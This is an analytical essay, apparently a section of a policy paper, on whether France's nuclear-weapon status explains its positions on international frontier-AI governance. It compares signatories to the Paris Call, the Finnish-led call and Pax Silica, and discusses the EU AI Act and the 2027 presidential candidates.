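On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the United States gathered a different group in San Francisco, where ten countries of its Pax Silica initiative signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Washington had launched the initiative in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals and chips. Daily Excelsior's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Safeguard AI Supply Chains* lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

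France was not among them. Neither the French nor the American government appears to have said whether France was asked to join, so it is unclear whether France refused or the United States left it out. No EU member was on the list, not even the Netherlands, where ASML is based. This suggests the reason may have more to do with Europe, or with how the United States deals with it, than with France in particular.

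The ten signatories agreed on what they regard as sensitive technology and decided to set up five working groups, on subjects including security, supply chains and the adoption of AI. They reportedly did not deny chips to anyone else. But countries that define sensitive technology together may later control its export together, using a list that other countries had no part in writing. Washington had wanted France in the London talks on nuclear exports because French firms could have undercut any rule the others agreed on. France doesn't make the leading AI chips, so Washington needs France less this time.

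The four declarations drew very different groups of countries:

| Country | Paris summit, February 2025 | Finnish-led call, at its launch | Paris Call, 10 November list | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| United States | No | No | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
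| Japan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Finland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

France signed the two declarations that it had organized but neither of the other two. It never explained one of the missing signatures, and the United States may never have sought the other, so they are weak evidence that France signs only what it has written. Canada and the Netherlands signed the Finnish-led call as well as both French texts.

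### A laboratory with six partners

France's latest act on AI is a project to build the technology, and it sets no rules. On 2 December 2026 France launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), they will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a laboratory for what the French presidency calls sovereign AI research.

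EFAI does not ask anyone to recognize a right, so it is not a bid for holder status. It could support such a bid later if a treaty based that status on past training runs, but France would have to share the credit with the other six countries involved. A model from this laboratory would belong in some sense to all seven, and a treaty that granted rights state by state would have to specify which of them the model counted for. The American Diffusion Rule had placed two of the seven, Poland and Luxembourg, in its capped group and the other five, including France, in its favoured group.

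## Does nuclear status explain what France wants in AI?

France would not necessarily demand a holder's seat in an AI regime and refuse a place in the lower tier, even if it values its recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, prizes its independence from Washington, and sees AI as comparable to the atom. It would do so only if its nuclear rank carried over to AI, independence were French leaders' real goal, France were free to make the choice by itself, and Macron's successor made the same choice.

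### Carrying the rank over

French diplomats have worked within the NPT, a two-tier treaty, for more than thirty years, and the same ministry would handle talks on AI. They know how to defend an upper tier, and Barrot has already cited France's permanent seat when explaining why it took AI to the Security Council. AI and nuclear weapons also overlap in one area, nuclear command. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised the NPT review conference that humans would stay in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. If governments turned that promise into a treaty, the nuclear-armed states, including France, would be its obvious members.

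France qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT because it already had the bomb when the treaty was drafted. The same rule applied to frontier AI in late 2026 would recognize the United States and China, whose companies train the most capable models, but not France. France would have to argue from what it might build later or from its rank in other fields. That case would be weaker than India's case for nuclear-weapon status, since India has the bomb.

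French politicians disagree on whether France could still qualify. At a debate on AI in Marseille on 25 September 2026, Laurent Marcangeli, speaking for the centre-right presidential candidate Édouard Philippe, said of the race to build large chatbots, "Nous n'y participons pas" (we are not taking part in it). He preferred robotics, health and defence. Paul Midy, speaking for former prime minister Gabriel Attal, argued that with €30 billion Mistral could compete with the American leaders. According to Clubic's *Qui financera l’IA française, qui en récoltera les gains ?* (2026), his benchmark was the $30 billion raise Anthropic announced in February.

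Midy's sum is more than the €25 billion of public money that the government's AI commission had wanted for the whole field over five years, but it is small compared with American spending. FrenchWeb's *Présidentielle 2027* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $580 billion of AI investment in the United States in 2026, or roughly €30 billion every three weeks. Much of that money goes into data centres that serve many companies, so the comparison is a little unfair to Mistral. Still, it makes Marcangeli's view of the very top of the field look more realistic than Midy's.

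France's nuclear experience could lead it to oppose a tiered AI regime rather than support one. French officials know from the NPT how hard it is to move a fixed line between states. If they doubt that France would qualify for the top tier in AI, they might try to stop anyone from drawing such a line until it does. The Paris Call, with the same duties for every state, would suit that aim.

France's existing rank gives it some protection. If other governments wrote a tiered treaty and France stayed out, the Security Council could not impose sanctions over a French veto, and few states would threaten a nuclear-armed country with force. Refusing to join is therefore safer for France than for Canada, which has neither a veto nor nuclear weapons. But France's rank gives nobody a reason to grant it a holder's seat, and it would not stop the United States from refusing to sell France chips.

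### Independence and its rivals

Pax Silica is a useful test of the independence motive because Washington designed and leads the group. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who started it, told the *Financial Times* that it would help shape an American alternative to projects such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, which emphasizes "digital sovereignty". According to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, he thought the idea of digital sovereignty could lead countries to invest in inefficient duplicates. Sovereignty is close to the official aim of French AI policy, and a French substitute for an American model is presumably the kind of duplicate he meant.

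On 25 June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Sweden, Finland and Norway as members of the consortium, but not France. Macron named the first five as partners in forward deterrence in March, and Norway joined that policy in May and Finland in September. Most of France's partners in deterrence therefore belong to an American AI group that France apparently has not joined. The list may be incomplete, since it has 21 names and XYZ reports that the total was due to reach 24 that week.

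However, the EU itself also joined. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, signed for it on 23 June at the ceremony where Germany and Greece joined, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). Six days earlier, Macron had called the American reaction to Anthropic's models "strictly nationalist". EU sources had said in early June that member states had given preliminary consent. France does not appear to have objected, though it is unclear whether it could have blocked the signature on its own.

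*La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, infoLibre's Spanish version of an article from the French news site Mediapart, contrasts European talk of a "Gaullist moment" with what it describes as advanced vassalage. That is too strong for a non-binding declaration about supply chains. Joining gave no American a veto over French AI, so it did not compromise the narrow kind of independence found in French nuclear doctrine. But it is hard to see why France did not join in its own name, as Germany did, if its leaders want only that narrow independence, or why they let the EU join so quietly if they want something broader.

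Other motives could produce much the same behaviour. France gains whenever the Security Council takes up a subject, because it has a veto there and several larger countries do not. The veto explains the meeting of 23 September better than nuclear status does, since France had its permanent seat before it had nuclear weapons. It does not explain the proposed G7 testing group or the European laboratory, which are unrelated to the Council.

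Support for Mistral may also explain France's position. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, took part in the meeting behind the Paris Call, which leaves room for companies to publish model weights. Stronger evidence comes from November 2023, when the EU was finishing its AI Act and France, Germany and Italy together argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models. Mistral was then lobbying for lighter rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Germany also had an AI developer, Aleph Alpha, but no nuclear weapons. A government that mainly wanted to protect such a company would resist any strict limits, while one that wanted a privileged rank would welcome a strict limit that exempted it.

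Another motive is the fear of being shut out, which any second-rank power can have. Attal has said that France will be "colonisés" (colonized) by the Americans and Chinese if it takes the wrong turn on AI in the next five years. To people who expect simply to use foreign models, he answered "ils vont nous racketter" (they will extort money from us), according to Boursorama's *Attal juge "sidérant" le peu de place de l'IA dans la présidentielle* (2026). Raphaël Glucksmann, a centre-left candidate, calls France a "digital colony" of American companies. Entrevue's *Présidentielle 2027* reports that most speakers at the Marseille debate, who came from eight political forces, wanted enough technological sovereignty to avoid complete dependence on American or Chinese groups. A country can hold these views without nuclear weapons, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere was making a similar argument in June from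 Canada, which has none.

These motives overlap so much that only an offer satisfying some of them and not others would show which matters most. Suppose a treaty named France as a holder but banned Mistral from publishing its weights. France would accept if it cared most about rank and refuse if it cared most about Mistral. A permanent place on the supervising council, with no right to build frontier models, might satisfy a government anxious about its standing at the UN. Guaranteed access to American models on fair terms might be enough for a government that only feared exclusion, but a Gaullist would worry about how long the guarantee would last. Nobody has made France any of these offers. The June order came closest to a test, and Macron responded by asking for access and promising money for French AI, which fits the fear of exclusion and the wish for independence about equally well.

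### Britain, Germany, India and Canada

If recognition as a nuclear-weapon state explained French conduct, Britain should have acted like France, and Germany and Canada should have acted differently from France. India is also a useful case because it has nuclear weapons but is not a recognized nuclear-weapon state.

| Country | Nuclear position | Dependence on Washington | Signed the Finnish-led call at launch | Signed the Paris Call by 10 November | Pax Silica |
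|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Recognized nuclear-weapon state | Decides alone; uses some American equipment | No | Yes, as convener | Not on the June list, except through the EU; did not sign in San Francisco |
| Britain | Recognized nuclear-weapon state | Decides alone; relies on American missiles | No | Not among the first six governments; on the Dutch list of 10 November | Early member; signed in San Francisco |
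| Germany | No weapons of its own; hosts American bombs | Relies on American nuclear protection | Yes | No | Joined in June; did not sign in San Francisco |
| India | Has weapons; outside the NPT | Not an American ally | No | No | Member by June; signed in San Francisco |
| Canada | No weapons | Relies on American nuclear protection | Yes | Yes | Not on the June list; did not sign in San Francisco |

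*Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) points out that Britain needs American help to maintain its Trident missiles and that its warhead design also has American roots. Britain could not keep the missiles working for decades against Washington's wishes. Germany chose in 2022 to buy the F-35A, which can carry American nuclear bombs, and is now also talking to France about deterrence. It is hedging, but still relies mainly on the United States.

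At first sight, the Finnish-led call fits the nuclear explanation well. The launch list in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) includes none of the nine nuclear-armed states. It does include South Africa, which dismantled its own nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan, which gave up the Soviet ones on its territory.

The pattern is less impressive after a little arithmetic. Leaders from 20 of the UN's 193 member states signed. If those signatures had fallen at random, the chance of all nine nuclear-armed states missing out would have been

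(173/193) × (172/192) × … × (165/185) ≈ 0.37

or more than one in three. Small states with little stake in AI make up much of that pool, so the G20 is a fairer one. Of its 19 member countries, six have nuclear weapons and five signed. The chance that all five signatories would come from the 13 without weapons is

1,287 / 11,628 ≈ 0.11

where the first number counts the ways to choose five countries from those 13 and the second counts the ways to choose five from all 19. One in nine is suggestive, but governments do not sign at random, and the nuclear-armed members of the G20 have other things in common. Several are large and have important AI industries. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global për të menaxhuar rreziqet* sorts the absentees that way, naming India, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France as other AI players that stayed out along with the United States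 and China. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons. And seven weeks later France signed the Paris Call, so having the bomb clearly doesn't stop a government from signing this sort of text. Britain was not among the six governments first announced as signatories, though the Dutch government's list of the next morning includes it.

Britain was one of the six allies with which Washington started Pax Silica, and in November it signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration, as published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), reaffirms cooperation to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". France did neither. Both countries are recognized nuclear-weapon states, so something else must explain the difference, and Britain's greater reliance on Washington is an obvious possibility.

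The other countries do not fit this explanation very well. Canada also depends on the United States for its defence, yet it was not on the June list and did not sign in November. India is not an American ally, has refused the NPT as unequal for far longer than France did, and was outside the favoured group under the Diffusion Rule, but it still joined Pax Silica. A government that resents tiers set by others can evidently still join an American-led group when the terms are useful, much as France joined the NPT in 1992.

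Counting only what each country did in its own name, Canada matches France on two of these three initiatives, India on one and Germany on none. Britain matches France on one according to the first list of Paris Call signatories and on two according to the Dutch list. Either way, Canada, which has no nuclear weapons, matches France at least as often as Britain, which has the same nuclear status as France. This suggests that recognition as a nuclear-weapon state is neither sufficient for the French position nor necessary for most of it.

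Five countries are too few to conclude much more from. Nuclear status, a permanent Council seat, dependence on Washington, EU membership and a national AI company could each matter, so several explanations will fit any pattern in the table. Isolating the effect of nuclear status would require a country that resembled France in everything else. Germany comes closest, as another large EU and G7 member with AI developers, but it also lacks a permanent seat and relies on American nuclear protection. Britain is a recognized nuclear-weapon state with a permanent seat, but it has left the EU. The signatures are also poor evidence of motive, particularly as France has not explained why it held back from the Finnish-led call.

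### What Brussels already decides

A French president can use nuclear weapons without anyone's consent, but EU law has already moved some decisions about AI from Paris to Brussels. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises the makers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the maker to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or take it off the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to Mistral, and the French government cannot exempt the company.

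The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. France can therefore equip its forces with such systems without asking the AI Office.

The Commission's powers within the EU also affect who may negotiate with other countries. Under the EU treaties, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules. The Commission recommends opening talks and usually conducts them. The member governments authorize the talks and approve the result, normally by a majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France has about 15% of that population and would need at least three other governments to block a decision. In September 2024 the Commission signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI for the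 whole Union.

It is less clear who would negotiate a treaty on the right to train frontier models. The AI Act deals mainly with models that companies put on the European market, and it sets no limit on who may build one. Commission lawyers could argue that such a treaty would still affect the Act. French lawyers could reply that the subject is security, on which EU governments generally decide unanimously, so France would have a veto. Barrot and Macron have described the dangers of AI as a matter of collective security, and Vautrin has designated defence AI as an essential security interest, which would help the French case. The most likely compromise is an agreement that both the Union and its member states sign.

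France and the Commission have not always worked together on AI this autumn. The Commission's president signed the Finnish-led call, but France did not. The dpa-AFX report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* pointed out that no EU representative was on the Élysée's list for the Paris Call meeting and raised the question of whether the initiative was bypassing the EU. Three weeks later the Commission was a partner in the EFAI laboratory.

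### Sharing a seat with Europe

France has been willing to add permanent members to the UN Security Council but has refused to share its own seat. In 2018 Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, suggested turning the French seat into an EU seat, and French officials rejected the idea. The Treaty of Aachen, which the two countries signed a few weeks later, made a separate permanent seat for Germany a priority of their joint diplomacy.

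France has shared far more in civil nuclear energy. It was a founding member of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which began work in 1958. European inspectors check French civil nuclear material, and the community legally owns France's civil plutonium and enriched uranium. The Euratom treaty exempts material for defence, so France has accepted European oversight of its civil nuclear industry for almost seventy years while keeping the military side to itself.

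An AI regime could copy that division. The EU would hold the right to train frontier models, and a European body would account for the computing power and deal with inspectors. France would keep its military systems out of the arrangement. This need not conflict with French nuclear doctrine, since independence of decision concerns the use of weapons and has never meant that France makes all its industrial rules alone. It would also ease France's problem with thresholds, because seven governments pooling their computing are more likely to exceed 10^26 operations than Mistral is alone.

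The division between civil and military uses would be harder to maintain in AI than in Euratom. A reactor operator cannot turn civil uranium into a weapon without much further work, whereas the same AI model can write invoices for a company and sort intelligence for an army. De Gaulle objected to the Nassau terms that France could hardly pull its weapons out of a joint force in mid-war, and a French general would have the same worry if French forces came to rely on a model in a shared data centre that a European body could order shut down. Letting France run its own copy on its own machines would address this worry. Open weights make that easier, as long as France has the chips.

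A shared seat could therefore satisfy the doctrine if it covered only civil models, or if France could keep running a model after its partners withdrew consent. It would be hard to reconcile with the wish for national rank, because Luxembourg would then be a holder in the same sense as France. French reactions to a concrete proposal of this kind would be better evidence of the motive than any speech so far.

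### After Macron

Macron's second term ends in 2027, and the constitution bars him from a third consecutive term. Boursorama's *Bloqués dans les années 70* (2026) reported that polls in early December 2026 had Marine Le Pen, of the far-right National Rally, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, of the radical left, reaching the second round. Both want to loosen France's ties to NATO. Barrot called their proposals anachronistic and dangerous, and said allies would see a departure as a cowardly betrayal.

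Le Pen would leave NATO's integrated command, as de Gaulle did in 1966, but stay in the alliance. Moise (2026), in *Franța, în fața unei decizii strategice*, reports that she would wait until the war in Ukraine was over. She said in October that any concession on nuclear weapons, an instrument of sovereignty, would be "an act of treason", as quoted in Spanish in ABC Color's *Le Pen* (2026), and promised to return to de Gaulle's policy of independence, equidistance and constancy. In May she wrote that sharing French deterrence "means abolishing it". This misdescribes Macron's policy, since he shares no part of the decision to fire. But she and her party's president, Jordan Bardella, also object to spreading French nuclear forces across Europe, which he does propose.

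Mélenchon would take France out of NATO altogether. According to Fakti.bg's *Barrot Condemned Le Pen and Mélenchon’s Plans for NATO*, his party and the Greens agreed on 30 November to a gradual withdrawal, beginning with the integrated command. His party's coordinator, Manuel Bompard, says that first step would start immediately after a victory, while the Greens want the National Assembly to consider each later step. Green members vote on the agreement on 13 December. Mélenchon accepted the French nuclear deterrent in earlier campaigns, but the Greens have long favoured nuclear disarmament, so the two parties may find it harder to agree on nuclear weapons than on NATO.

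Both candidates have been much vaguer about AI. At a debate organized by the main employers' federation, Le Pen supported the use of robots and digital technology in companies. She has not said what France should want from an international AI agreement, but her foreign policy gives some clues. In an interview that Elbalad News reported in Arabic, she objected to the EU conducting diplomacy for its members and said France should speak for its own interests, not for all 27 countries, so she would probably dislike a shared European seat. She also wants France to keep an equal distance from the great powers, which would be difficult inside the group of democracies that Macron asked for at Evian.

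Mélenchon said in the same debate that he wanted a "French AI", a quantum computer and a spaceplane. Hadjadji (2026), in *Mélenchon et l'IA*, reports that Mélenchon proposes to "encadrer et réguler" (supervise and regulate) the industry, and asks whether this is rather mild for a movement that promises a break with the present system. Mélenchon's party also wants a moratorium on some data centres that it does not regard as sovereign. He has praised Macron's call for a world authority on AI, so he might prefer one set of rules for every country to a tiered club.

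The candidates most interested in AI want France to work with other European countries. Glucksmann says France can succeed only with the rest of Europe and has asked for "un projet Manhattan sur l'IA" (a Manhattan Project for AI), after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. This is the most explicit nuclear comparison of the campaign, and he used it to argue for a European effort. FrenchWeb notes that he has not yet explained who would run the project. Attal wants a small circle of European countries to form an economic, technological and ecological federation. A shared seat would be much easier to imagine under either of them than under Le Pen.

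France has previously dropped a European project after a change of leader. Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz recall that a French government proposed a joint nuclear weapons programme with Italy and West Germany in the late 1950s, and that de Gaulle ended it when he returned to power in 1958. They fear that forward deterrence, which Macron had about 18 months to establish before the presidential election, will meet the same end. The EFAI laboratory is at even greater risk, because it will be only a few months old when the next president takes office. Support for Mistral looks safer, since none of the leading candidates wants France to rely entirely on American models.

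France's refusal to depend on Washington would thus probably outlast Macron. So far, however, none of these candidates appears to have demanded a holder's seat or claimed that French nuclear weapons entitle France to special rights in AI. Attal has called it "sidérant" (staggering) how little the campaign deals with the subject. Whoever wins will have made few promises about international AI policy, and the officials who worked on the Paris Call may well write the first French reply to any treaty.
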